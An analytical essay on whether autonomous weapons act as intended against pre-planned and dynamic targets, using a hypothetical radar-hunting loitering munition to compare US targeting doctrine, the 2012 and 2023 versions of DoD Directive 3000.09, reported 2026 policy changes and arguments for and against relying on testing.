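# Whether autonomous weapons respond as intended to pre-planned and dynamic targeting

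## Planned and unplanned targets, and what it means for a weapon to respond as intended

Targeting is choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means. Armed forces do it in two ways. In pre-planned targeting, which US doctrine calls deliberate targeting, a staff prepares attacks on known or expected targets in advance. In dynamic targeting, forces attack unplanned targets, which they found or approved too late to include in those plans.

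An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders can use one against planned or unplanned targets. For a planned attack, the planners record the intended target, the place, the time and an estimate of who might be nearby. No such record exists for a target that nobody foresaw, and the weapon's software works from rules and training data that date from before the target appeared. Whether the weapon "responds as intended" therefore depends on whose intention is meant and how much of it anyone had stated by the time the weapon was activated.

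### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in an edition older than the May 2026 revision, distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting by time. Targeting is deliberate when the staff has enough time to put the target into a plan or an air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions. It is dynamic when the staff identifies the target too late for that, but the target still meets criteria tied to the commander's objectives. Deliberate planning usually looks one to three days ahead, while dynamic targeting covers the current 24 hours.

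US joint doctrine has long divided both planned and dynamic targets into two types. Planned targets are either scheduled, to be attacked at a set time, or on-call, with an attack prepared for a commander to order when needed. Dynamic targeting covers unscheduled targets, which the staff knew about but had not included in the plan for that period, and unanticipated targets, which nobody expected to find. NATO doctrine makes the same main distinction between deliberate and dynamic targeting.

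The U.S. Air Force considers it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets. In its example, a land commander wants a bridge destroyed at a particular moment to trap an enemy column, which makes the bridge a planned target. If the column moves faster than expected and is about to cross, the commander may want the bridge's status changed and the attack brought forward, although only the time available has changed. The Air Force reissued this doctrine on 1 May 2026 with 50 revised definitions, and its newsletter, *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), stresses that dynamic targeting is a process rather than a type of mission.

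Both kinds of targeting are part of a larger six-phase cycle. The commander sets objectives, guidance and intent; the staff develops and prioritizes targets; specialists analyse which capabilities suit them; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the missions; and everyone assesses the results. The commander therefore formally sets intent in the first phase, well before anyone chooses a weapon. The U.S. Air Force instruction *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (June 2026) shows how much work then goes into a single planned target. Analysts measure its coordinates, match a weapon to it and estimate the collateral damage. If a unit adjusts the weapon solution from higher headquarters, the person with authority over the engagement must validate the change before the mission.

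Dynamic targeting also involves some preparation. Under the same instruction, mission planners check their pairing of weapons and targets against a "dynamic targeting (DT) game plan". So before take-off someone has usually considered the kinds of target that may appear, though no one has examined the specific target that does.

### One munition, two radars

Loitering munitions can illustrate these distinctions. They are drones with warheads that circle over an area and dive on their targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy, which could already detect and attack radar emitters in the early 1990s and was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

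The munition in this example carries a radio receiver, a camera and a stored library of radar signals. A force wants to send aircraft at 04:00 through a corridor covered by an air-defence battery with a truck-mounted radar. In the planned case, reconnaissance found the radar at a known site two days ago, and planners have scheduled an attack for 03:40. In the unplanned case, the munition is already in the air when a radar of the same type starts transmitting from the edge of a village twelve kilometres away, where nobody expected one.

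An attack on a planned or unplanned target has to go through six steps, which militaries call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A failure at any step can stop the attack.

Finding means detecting something that may be a target, here a burst of radar energy. Fixing means identifying and locating the object precisely enough to attack it. A single bearing gives only a direction, so the fix needs a second bearing or a view from the camera. Tracking means following the object until somebody attacks it or decides not to. A truck-mounted radar can switch off and drive away, and the fix is then out of date.

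The fourth step, "target", involves much of the judgment. The staff weighs what the object is worth, picks a weapon, checks the rules of engagement and the risk to civilians, and obtains approval. The fifth step, "engage", is the attack itself. The sixth, "assess", is finding out what the attack achieved, for instance whether the radar has gone silent because it was destroyed or because its crew switched it off.

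At the known site, people complete most of the first four steps over two days before launch, with time to argue about them. At the village, all four happen in the minutes before the radar stops transmitting or the munition runs out of fuel. An operator may still perform them in that time with help from the munition's sensors, or the munition's software may run the chain from find to engage by itself.

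Two researchers have used this sequence to argue against judging human control only at the moment of firing. Mark Roorda, in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), identified the decisions about objectives, targets, weapons and conditions of use that people make during the alliance's cycle, before they activate an autonomous weapon. Merel Ekelhof, in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), argued that control is spread over many people in the process, and that a pilot who releases a guided bomb on planned coordinates may depend almost entirely on what others established earlier. This argument is persuasive for the known site, because people examined that radar at that location and approved an attack on it. It is less persuasive for the radar at the village, because the earlier phases settled a type of target and perhaps an area, but nobody estimated the harm around the truck.

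### Who selects the target

The usual definitions of autonomy in weapons come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself after activation. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reproduces the part of this definition that includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to select and engage targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Writers outside the Pentagon often refer instead to a human "in the loop", who approves each engagement, and a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene.

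These definitions don't require a weapon to discriminate well between targets. Ross Coffman, a retired US Army lieutenant general, gave Schogol, a reporter at the military news site *Task & Purpose*, the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. Such a device would count as autonomous because the machine, not a person, takes the last action, even though it could hardly tell a soldier from an animal.

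Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how forces use it as well as on its hardware. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can recognize and track targets and complete a whole mission by itself. Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, reports that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so forces use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. For the same reason, claims that a weapon operated autonomously can be disputed. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible autonomous use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, but the drone's manufacturer rejects that description. Ukrainian intelligence has also called Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, autonomous.

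The boundary is least clear where an operator selects a group. The Pentagon allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the operator's selection has arguably lapsed and the drones are selecting targets themselves. The weapon would then have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in flight, with no change to its software.

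Official reassurances can blur these categories further. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) had already rejected that account of the policy, which, it reports, defense officials kept repeating at conferences. The essay's reading is more accurate, because the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise judgment when activating a weapon without approving each target it later attacks. The policy's wording does not show whether US forces have always kept a person in the loop in practice.

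How much notice the staff had of a target is therefore independent of who picks the object that the weapon hits. The munition can be used against a planned or an unplanned target, and in either case a person or the weapon can pick the object.

| | A person designates the object | The weapon selects the object |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned target** | An operator loads the coordinates and image of the radar at the known site, and the munition attacks that radar. | Planners schedule a strike on the site. On arrival the munition searches a set area and attacks an emitter that matches its library. |
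| **Dynamic target** | The radar at the village starts transmitting. An operator sees the detection and assigns the munition to it. | The munition detects the radar at the village, matches its signal and attacks, with no further action by anyone. |

The upper right-hand cell is easy to overlook. It covers strikes that may have been in the order for two days, with a set time and map reference, but in which software still chooses the object to attack.

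The doctrine's terms fit the lower right-hand cell poorly. In dynamic targeting as staffs practise it, somebody identifies an object and then decides whether to attack it. With a weapon that selects its own targets, the approval comes first and covers a description, such as any radar of this type, in this area, before this hour. The staff anticipated the kind of radar found at the village but never considered that particular one, so it is unclear whether it counts as a planned target. When asking whether the weapon behaves as intended, it makes sense to treat the radar as unplanned, since nobody had weighed that object and its surroundings when the munition took off.

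### Developer intent and user intent

The munition's developers and its users each have intentions for it. Developer intent is what the weapon was specified and built to do. In the example, that is to attack an emitter whose signal matches the library, inside the assigned area and within the assigned period. User intent is what the commander and operator meant to happen in this particular attack. They want the battery that covers the corridor out of action by 04:00 and nobody in the village killed.

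A weapon can meet its specification without serving the commander's purpose, partly because sensors can detect only some of a target's characteristics. The U.S. Air Force lists physical, functional, cognitive, environmental and temporal characteristics. Sensors can detect physical ones, such as a shape or a radio signature. Functional ones concern what the target does within the enemy's system, and analysts often cannot observe them directly and must infer them, sometimes by speculating. Developers can write a signature into a specification and test the weapon against it, but the commander's reason for the attack is functional. For example, a radar may guide missiles that threaten aircraft. In the Air Force's account, a target matters only because of what it enables the enemy to do.

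Crossing the two intentions gives four possible outcomes.

The munition may satisfy both. It dives on the radar at the known site at 03:40, the battery goes blind and the aircraft pass.

A munition may meet its specification and still defeat its user's purpose. Suppose the battery's crew has driven the working radar away and left an old one of the same type transmitting at the site. The munition finds a matching signal in the right area at the right time and destroys the old radar. The developer's test engineers would score this as a success, but the corridor is still closed. The result is worse in the village example, where the signal matches and the munition attacks, but the blast reaches a house that the commander would have waited to spare if anyone had asked.

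A weapon may depart from its specification and still serve the user. For example, a fault in the image software could send the munition into the generator truck beside a radar antenna, cutting the radar's power. This outcome is dangerous in the longer run because nobody at headquarters has a reason to complain, so the fault stays in the software and may recur when something other than a generator is beside the target.

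Or it may fail on both counts. The software wrongly matches a civilian weather radar, which the specification excluded, and the munition destroys it.

The attack on the weather radar is an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on a person or object that the user did not mean to attack. The Pentagon requires designers to match safety features, controls and protection against tampering to the possible consequences of such an attack. A weapon can also fail its user without attacking the wrong target. If the battery switches to a newer radar that is not in the munition's library, the munition circles until it runs out of fuel and attacks nothing. It has worked as specified and harmed no one by mistake, but it has left the aircraft exposed. Evaluators would miss this case if they counted only wrongful attacks, and would miss the house in the village if they counted only hits.

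The two intentions also differ in how well an outsider can check them. A specification is written before the weapon is built, and engineers can compare the weapon's behaviour with it line by line. User intent changes with each attack, and much of it goes unstated because any competent officer would take it for granted. Planning puts much of that intent in writing, as coordinates, a chosen weapon and a damage estimate. When the target is unplanned and the weapon selects it, the evaluator has to infer what the commander would have wanted from guidance the commander wrote before the target appeared.

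### The doctrine revision of April 2026

US doctrine has begun to allow for machines that act earlier in this chain. The Pentagon approved a revised edition of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. The circulating accounts all rest on a single Bloomberg report of 25 June 2026, so they do not independently confirm one another. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, reports that a human operator initiates each action under existing rules, while the new text envisages systems in which AI could start certain steps under human supervision. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, gives the wording as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The article also quotes the doctrine's warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

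Wondrasek concludes that this ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The quoted words do not go that far, because "actions" could refer to almost any link in the kill chain. An AI system initiates an action whether it turns a camera towards a new radar emission, nominates the radar for attack, or attacks it. Amoussou's "certain steps" suggests something narrower than the trigger. Wondrasek also describes commanders who hold a veto at machine speed, but quotes nothing from the text to support this. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language item from the Russian state outlet, contains a stronger claim, that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's rivals may require fully autonomous systems. Neither Amoussou nor Wondrasek reports this, and it deserves little weight on Sputnik's word alone.

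A defense official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. That statement and the reported passage can both be accurate, because the official was describing tools now in use and the passage concerns a possible future. The scope of the official's statement also depends on which tools the official meant. Much military AI consists of decision support systems, which recommend targets or courses of action to people. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, maps these separately from autonomous weapons across the phases of the targeting cycle. A system that starts its own searches but only recommends targets would fit the reported wording.

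The U.S. Air Force reissued its targeting doctrine on 1 May with changes from the joint publication. This is consistent with the joint publication having been approved in April, although the Air Force did not say which edition it used. If the reported wording is accurate, it would matter most in dynamic targeting, where a person who only monitors the system has the least time to notice that the radar stands beside a house. The commander's intent would then have to be in the system before the target appears.

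There are three positions on whether people can foresee well enough, before deployment, how these weapons will respond to unplanned targets. Defenders of testing and review hold that careful trials, legal and technical scrutiny and well-defined limits on use can give commanders enough confidence. Sceptics hold that nobody can foresee the response well enough, because neither the target nor its surroundings were available for testing. Advocates of early fielding hold that forces should start using the weapons soon and correct them based on the results, because combat reveals faults that no trial would find.

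## The case that testing and review can give enough confidence

Armed forces have always used weapons they know will sometimes fail. Some shells don't explode and some bombs miss, but commanders use them because testers have measured how often this happens and planners can allow for it. People who trust testing and review apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. A weapon that selects its own targets can fail in more ways than a shell, so they think it needs stricter tests, better-trained operators and approval by more senior officials. They would still judge it the same way as other weapons, by how often it fails and whether the military purpose justifies the risk.

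The main official statement of this view is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that also supplies the usual definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, amended it lightly in 2017, and replaced it in January 2023 with a longer directive of the same name.

The policy's 2023 glossary closely follows the older reasoning. It defines minimizing failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level by never attacking anything. It lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as a cause of failure, alongside coding errors, jamming and decoys. The glossary thus treats unforeseen situations as another source of failure that good design and testing can reduce, though sceptics deny that they belong on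 the same list.

### What the weapon has to do

Both versions require realistic testing by developers and then operational testing, in which real users try a production-like system under conditions meant to resemble combat. The weapon must "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". In 2023 the department added that these adversaries take "realistic and practicable countermeasures".

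For the radar-hunting munition, this means that testers need an opposing team that can switch the radar off, drive it away or set up a decoy, because flying the munition against a radar that keeps transmitting from one spot isn't enough. The added words help testers because they only have to reproduce things an enemy could actually do. But this limit also creates a weakness, because an enemy who adapts will look for a countermeasure that the testers had dismissed as impracticable.

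"As anticipated" mostly concerns developer intent, since the people who specify and test the weapon are the ones who anticipate its behaviour. The next requirement concerns user intent. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing.

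The 2012 directive limited an autonomous weapon's engagements in time but not in area. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. A smaller change matters when an enemy jams communications. The 2012 directive required a weapon to "seek" the operator's input, while the 2023 version requires it to "obtain" that input. Read literally, the newer wording forbids a munition from attacking if its request for input goes unanswered.

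How much these limits achieve depends on where planners draw them. If they confine the munition to within five kilometres of the known site, it is not allowed to attack the radar that starts transmitting from the village twelve kilometres away, so that unplanned target is no longer a problem. But if planners expect the battery to move, they may draw an area that includes the village. The munition can then attack that radar within every limit on time and place, even though a house stands beside it.

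Other provisions address the risk to the house. In 2023 the department added a check that the weapon's design and planned use together account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". The directive's definition of an unintended engagement also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. By that definition, the munition could destroy the right radar and still fail because it did too much damage to the house. The directive therefore covers user intent fairly well on paper, but whether a weapon follows that intent is much harder to test. An engineer can check from a flight log whether the munition stayed inside a circle, but can check whether it did too much damage to the house only if someone has already stated how much the commander would accept to destroy that radar.

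### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The best-known change from the 2012 version to the 2023 version is that testing, training and doctrine "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons behave as required, rather than "will ensure" that they do. Scharre calls this a softer requirement.

Taken literally, "ensure" in the 2012 wording requires a guarantee. No finite series of trials can provide one for a weapon that faces a thinking opponent in open terrain, because the next battle may include something the trials left out. A tester under that wording could refuse to certify any such weapon, or could certify it by treating "ensure" as a weaker requirement without saying so.

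Testers can meet the standard of "sufficient confidence" if someone specifies what failure rate is tolerable, how certain the estimate must be, and which conditions it must cover. Those conditions form the weapon's operating envelope, meaning the terrain, weather, targets, bystanders and enemy action in which people are meant to use it. The directive gives no figure for the failure rate or the certainty. It requires the standard to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a munition that searches for ships on an empty sea could pass with weaker evidence than one that searches for radars among villages. It also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expected to help settle how safe a weapon must be. Testers need more trials as the tolerated failure rate falls, and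 the number soon becomes very large.

The newer wording is better for testers because it describes something they can produce. Without agreed thresholds, however, "sufficient" means whatever the approving officials will accept. The 2023 directive is also inconsistent about the change, because its separate section on testing still describes the aim as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

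Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to a different change, from "shall" to "will", arguing that "shall" indicates a legal obligation. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the department had not intended to change the meaning. The objection has limited force for testing because the main sentences on testing already used "will" in 2012. The organization's complaint about "appropriate levels of human judgment" is stronger because neither version defines what level is appropriate or names who decides.

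| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| **What testing and training must achieve** | They "will ensure" the required behaviour | They "will provide sufficient confidence" in it |
| **Limits on an engagement** | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| **If the weapon can't keep to them** | It stops or seeks operator input | It stops or obtains operator input |
| **Bystanders** | No separate check in the senior review | Reviewers verify that design and planned use account for risks to non-targets |
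| **Modified weapons** | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the change is substantial |
| **Lost communications** | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start selecting targets | No such clause |
| **Urgent waiver** | Can't remove the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |

The two versions also differ on what happens after the first operational tests. In 2012 the department required a regression test after every software change, repeating earlier checks to find out whether the change had damaged any critical safety feature. The 2023 directive requires the "best-available" methods and leaves more to the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office the Pentagon cut in 2025. But it also adds two conditions for fielding. There must be a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and tests must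 have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found later. Supporters of testing therefore expect to correct some faults in use, but only in a weapon that has already passed its tests.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before fielding, they must verify, among other things, that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that operators can understand its interface and that lawyers have completed their review.

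The 2023 directive exempts several kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, if they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, against equipment.

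The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new. Scharre notes that it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks, and that supervised defensive weapons no longer need people beside them who could switch them off by hand.

A munition that searches for radars and attacks them on its own fits none of these categories, so it needs both approvals. It needs them even if its operators plan to designate most targets themselves, because a weapon with an autonomous mode can't use the semi-autonomous exemption. The review thus applies to the weapons whose response to unplanned targets is hardest to predict. A weapon needs another review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside its original approval. Deciding whether retraining a target-recognition model on new images counts as such a change takes judgment, and an internal working group advises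 on it.

The 2012 rules required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not begin choosing targets if it lost communications. The 2023 rules dropped that clause. A weapon deliberately built to choose targets after losing communications would need review under the 2023 rules, because it would have an autonomous mode. Designers still have a general duty to minimize failures, but no specific clause now requires them to prevent a fault from causing the same behaviour.

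In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause doesn't mention legal review, but another paragraph still requires the military services to conduct it. Testing is still required under a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to check that it was good enough.

The written review procedure is demanding, but the public record gives little idea of how well it works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who later oversaw it, confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the revision, the department told DefenseScoop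 (2023) that it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't point to a weapon that the reviewers rejected or sent back.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the defense secretary until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires rigorous testing, with standard methods for testing national security AI due within 120 days.

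Its definitions are more demanding than its general tone suggests. It defines reliability as performance "as required, without failure, under given conditions" and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If an updated directive adopted that definition of robustness, testers would need evidence from outside the weapon's intended operating conditions. The radar in the village is roughly such a case if nobody planned for villages.

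Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He was concerned that a hurried update might shorten testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators. He asked how the new version would prevent attacks on US troops, what would protect civilians in host countries, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for preventing civilian harm. He also asked whether adversaries might deliberately provoke an accident in an allied country to get that country to restrict American bases or flights. Testers usually imagine an enemy who wants the munition to miss the radar, so this question adds another case to test, in which the enemy wants it to hit the house. NOTUS reported the following week that Gallego had received no reply, though his deadline of 26 June had not yet passed.

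Horowitz was less worried, telling NOTUS that the 2023 directive was drafted to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong reason to want reliable weapons, since an unreliable one might hit their own troops. But that incentive is weaker when the harm falls on strangers, and a force that fears losing a war may accept more risk. Horowitz still wanted Congress to put human decisions about the use of force into law. In a Council on Foreign Relations assessment, Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

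Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen", according to Puresource News, which republishes news items. On this view, the Pentagon can move fast if testing keeps pace, so the remark supports the case for testing more than the case against autonomous weapons.

The 2023 directive was still the latest known version in early December 2026, three months after the deadline for updating it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo on a planned command that is to spread drones and other autonomous systems through the armed forces, but mentions no new version of the directive. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with its joint targeting doctrine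 in April.

Congress has considered turning parts of the policy into law, which a defense secretary could not revise alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a committee approved such provisions. According to NOTUS, the Senate's annual defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report to Congress any incidents with autonomous weapons and details of its AI safety tests. The bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it again does not define those levels. The reporting duty may matter most for the argument about testing, because it would let at least some outsiders compare test results with what happened in use.

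Even strict enforcement would leave a gap, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and many of the programs that recommend targets to staffs fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, proposes treating kill-chain software as a weapon system in its own right. In dynamic targeting, the program that first labels the village radar as a target would then face the same tests as the munition that attacks it.

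### Rules for use in combat

Test results hold only for conditions like those of the test, so supporters of this position also need rules for commanders. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, proposed some for CNAS in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). His principles place the decision to use force with people in a responsible chain of command, who remain accountable for what happens after they activate the weapon. Under these principles, a commander who sends a munition after radars in a built-up area is responsible for the result, even if the software was never tested there.

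The Department of Defense's 2023 directive makes similar ideas mandatory. Commanders must use each weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing, certification and operator training. The services must certify that operators are trained to use appropriate judgment. They must also review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy action. The interface must show which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs.

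Staff have two days to compare the known radar site with the conditions in the test reports. The commander may have to make the same comparison for the village before launch, when setting the limits on what the munition may attack.

For this position to be right, officials must set a tolerable failure rate, and testers must be able to show with a feasible number of trials that the weapon stays below it. The trials must include unplanned targets and opponents free to deceive the weapon, and their results must predict how it behaves in battle. Reviewers must be willing to reject a weapon that fails, even when commanders want it urgently. When the weapon faces a situation outside its operating envelope, it or a person must recognize this in time to stop the attack.

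## The case that behaviour against unplanned targets cannot be foreseen well enough

Sceptics accept that engineers can test a weapon thoroughly inside its operating envelope, but they doubt that anyone can define that envelope for targets and surroundings that nobody has seen. Their argument is based on how autonomous weapons work, so it would apply to the radar-hunting munition even if its software had no faults.

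The argument starts from *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war. The study traces the core problem to the weapon being triggered by its environment. The person who activates it doesn't know or choose the specific target, or the time and place of the attack.

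1. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where.
2. The range of situations it may meet is open. Nobody can list them all beforehand, and some unlisted details would change whether the user wanted the attack.
3. Testers can try the weapon only in situations that they have thought of and can stage.
4. Tests therefore can't show that the weapon's choices will match the user's intent in the remaining situations.
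5. Nobody should launch an attack without reasonable certainty about its effects.
6. So nobody should send an autonomous weapon against unplanned targets unless something other than testing supplies that certainty.

The first premise is true even of a weapon with very simple software. Suppose the munition follows one fixed rule and attacks any emitter in its area that matches its library. An engineer could say exactly how it would respond to a given signal, but the commander still couldn't say which truck it would hit, because that depends on which crews switch on their radars and where they have parked. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), attribute unpredictability to a weapon's surroundings as well as to its software. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics that wants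 limits on military robots. Software that has learned from data can also make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. Better engineering may reduce those mistakes, but not the uncertainty about where the trucks will be.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is truer of some places than others. Many details could change a commander's mind about an attack in an inhabited valley, but few could when the target is a warship on the open sea.

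The third premise supports the fourth less than it seems to. Testers could draw conclusions about radars nobody has found yet, as pollsters do about people they have never questioned, if the trial sites were a fair sample of the places where radars will appear. But the enemy chooses those places, perhaps after learning the munition's weaknesses. The fourth premise is therefore a claim about how far battle will differ from the trials, and evidence could support or undermine it.

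Boulanin and colleagues draw the fifth premise from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. On their reading, a user needs enough control to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in an attack and to limit them as the law requires. "Reasonable certainty" is no more precise than the Pentagon's "sufficient confidence", but it applies to a single attack, while the Pentagon's phrase describes what testing should show about a weapon in general. A commander who sends a munition over a crowded valley could therefore lack reasonable certainty about what it will do there, even if its average record is good enough to satisfy the Pentagon.

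### The comparison with human soldiers

Heller, a professor of international law, objects in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as intended. Real soldiers are often exhausted, frightened or angry, and they have the same biases as other people. Heller cites a 1993 experiment by Perrin, Barnett and Walrath with anti-air warfare officers, whose work includes judging unexpected aircraft quickly. The officers gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions and remembered more of it, and experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

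Heller argues that if autonomous weapons obeyed the law of war at least as well as soldiers do, only objections of principle would remain. The legal duty to spare civilians could even require an army to use the weapons.

Many critics accept comparing autonomous weapons with people, but they compare them with a different kind of person. Heller quotes earlier work by Amoroso and Tamburrini that uses a "competent and conscientious" soldier as the benchmark, whereas Heller uses soldiers as they are. The choice could decide the case of the radar in the village, because a conscientious pilot would look at the house beside the truck and ask headquarters what to do, while a tired one might bomb both.

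Even the lower benchmark requires testing munitions and pilots against the same unplanned radars and counting their mistakes, so testers still have the problem of finding a fair sample. Every munition with the same software is also likely to misjudge the same scene until engineers correct the fault, whereas two pilots may misjudge different scenes for different reasons. And some of Heller's evidence for machine accuracy comes from tasks very unlike combat, such as sorting photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories, which one system did with about 95% accuracy. Heller shows that the comparison should include human error, but not that the munition would make fewer mistakes than a pilot.

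### Permitting autonomy within limits

Sceptics disagree about what follows from the argument. Boulanin and colleagues would let armed forces use autonomous weapons, but only after narrowing the possible situations enough to allow reasonable certainty. They propose doing this by combining three kinds of control.

Controls on the weapon's parameters restrict its task, its type of target, where and when it operates, and its effects, and include ways to deactivate it. Planners could allow the munition to attack one type of radar, once, before 04:00. They could also fit a smaller warhead, which might protect the house better than any software improvement, because an unforeseen building near the target matters less if the blast doesn't reach it.

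Controls on the environment keep the weapon and civilians apart. A force might use the weapon only over desert or open sea, or exclude civilians from an area during the operation. Controls through human–machine interaction let an operator supervise the weapon and intervene if there is time.

These controls have a military disadvantage. If planners forbid attacks in inhabited places, an enemy who discovers the rule can park radars in villages. The commander must then find a pilot or an operator to deal with the radar, send the aircraft by another route, or accept the danger to the aircraft.

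Limits on type, area, time and number also leave the house at risk if the village falls within them. Somebody needs information about the surroundings to know whether the commander would want an attack there. Planners can get it beforehand by choosing or clearing the area, or an operator can get it by watching during the flight.

### Prohibiting some weapons altogether

Other sceptics think that no set of limits is enough for some weapons. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control". They also want rules to ensure that the remaining autonomous weapons are never used without such control.

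The phrase has no agreed definition. Heller reports that most proposals follow three conditions from ICRAC. A person must be fully aware of the situation in the target area and able to react to changes, have time to deliberate about the target, and be able to stop the attack quickly. The munition in its autonomous mode meets none of these conditions once it loses contact with its operator. It's less clear whether the ban on targeting people would also cover the munition. Its software is designed to detect equipment, but a truck-mounted radar has a crew, and Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that the rules distinguish occupied vehicles from empty ones.

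Human Rights Watch judges the Pentagon's 2023 directive by these proposals and finds that it bans nothing. The directive accepts some risk, but the organization argues that it may be right never to let a weapon outside meaningful human control engage targets. It also regrets that the Pentagon deleted several references to "control", which covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the judgment to do so. A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The deletion matters for unplanned targets because judgment alone can't stop a weapon after launch.

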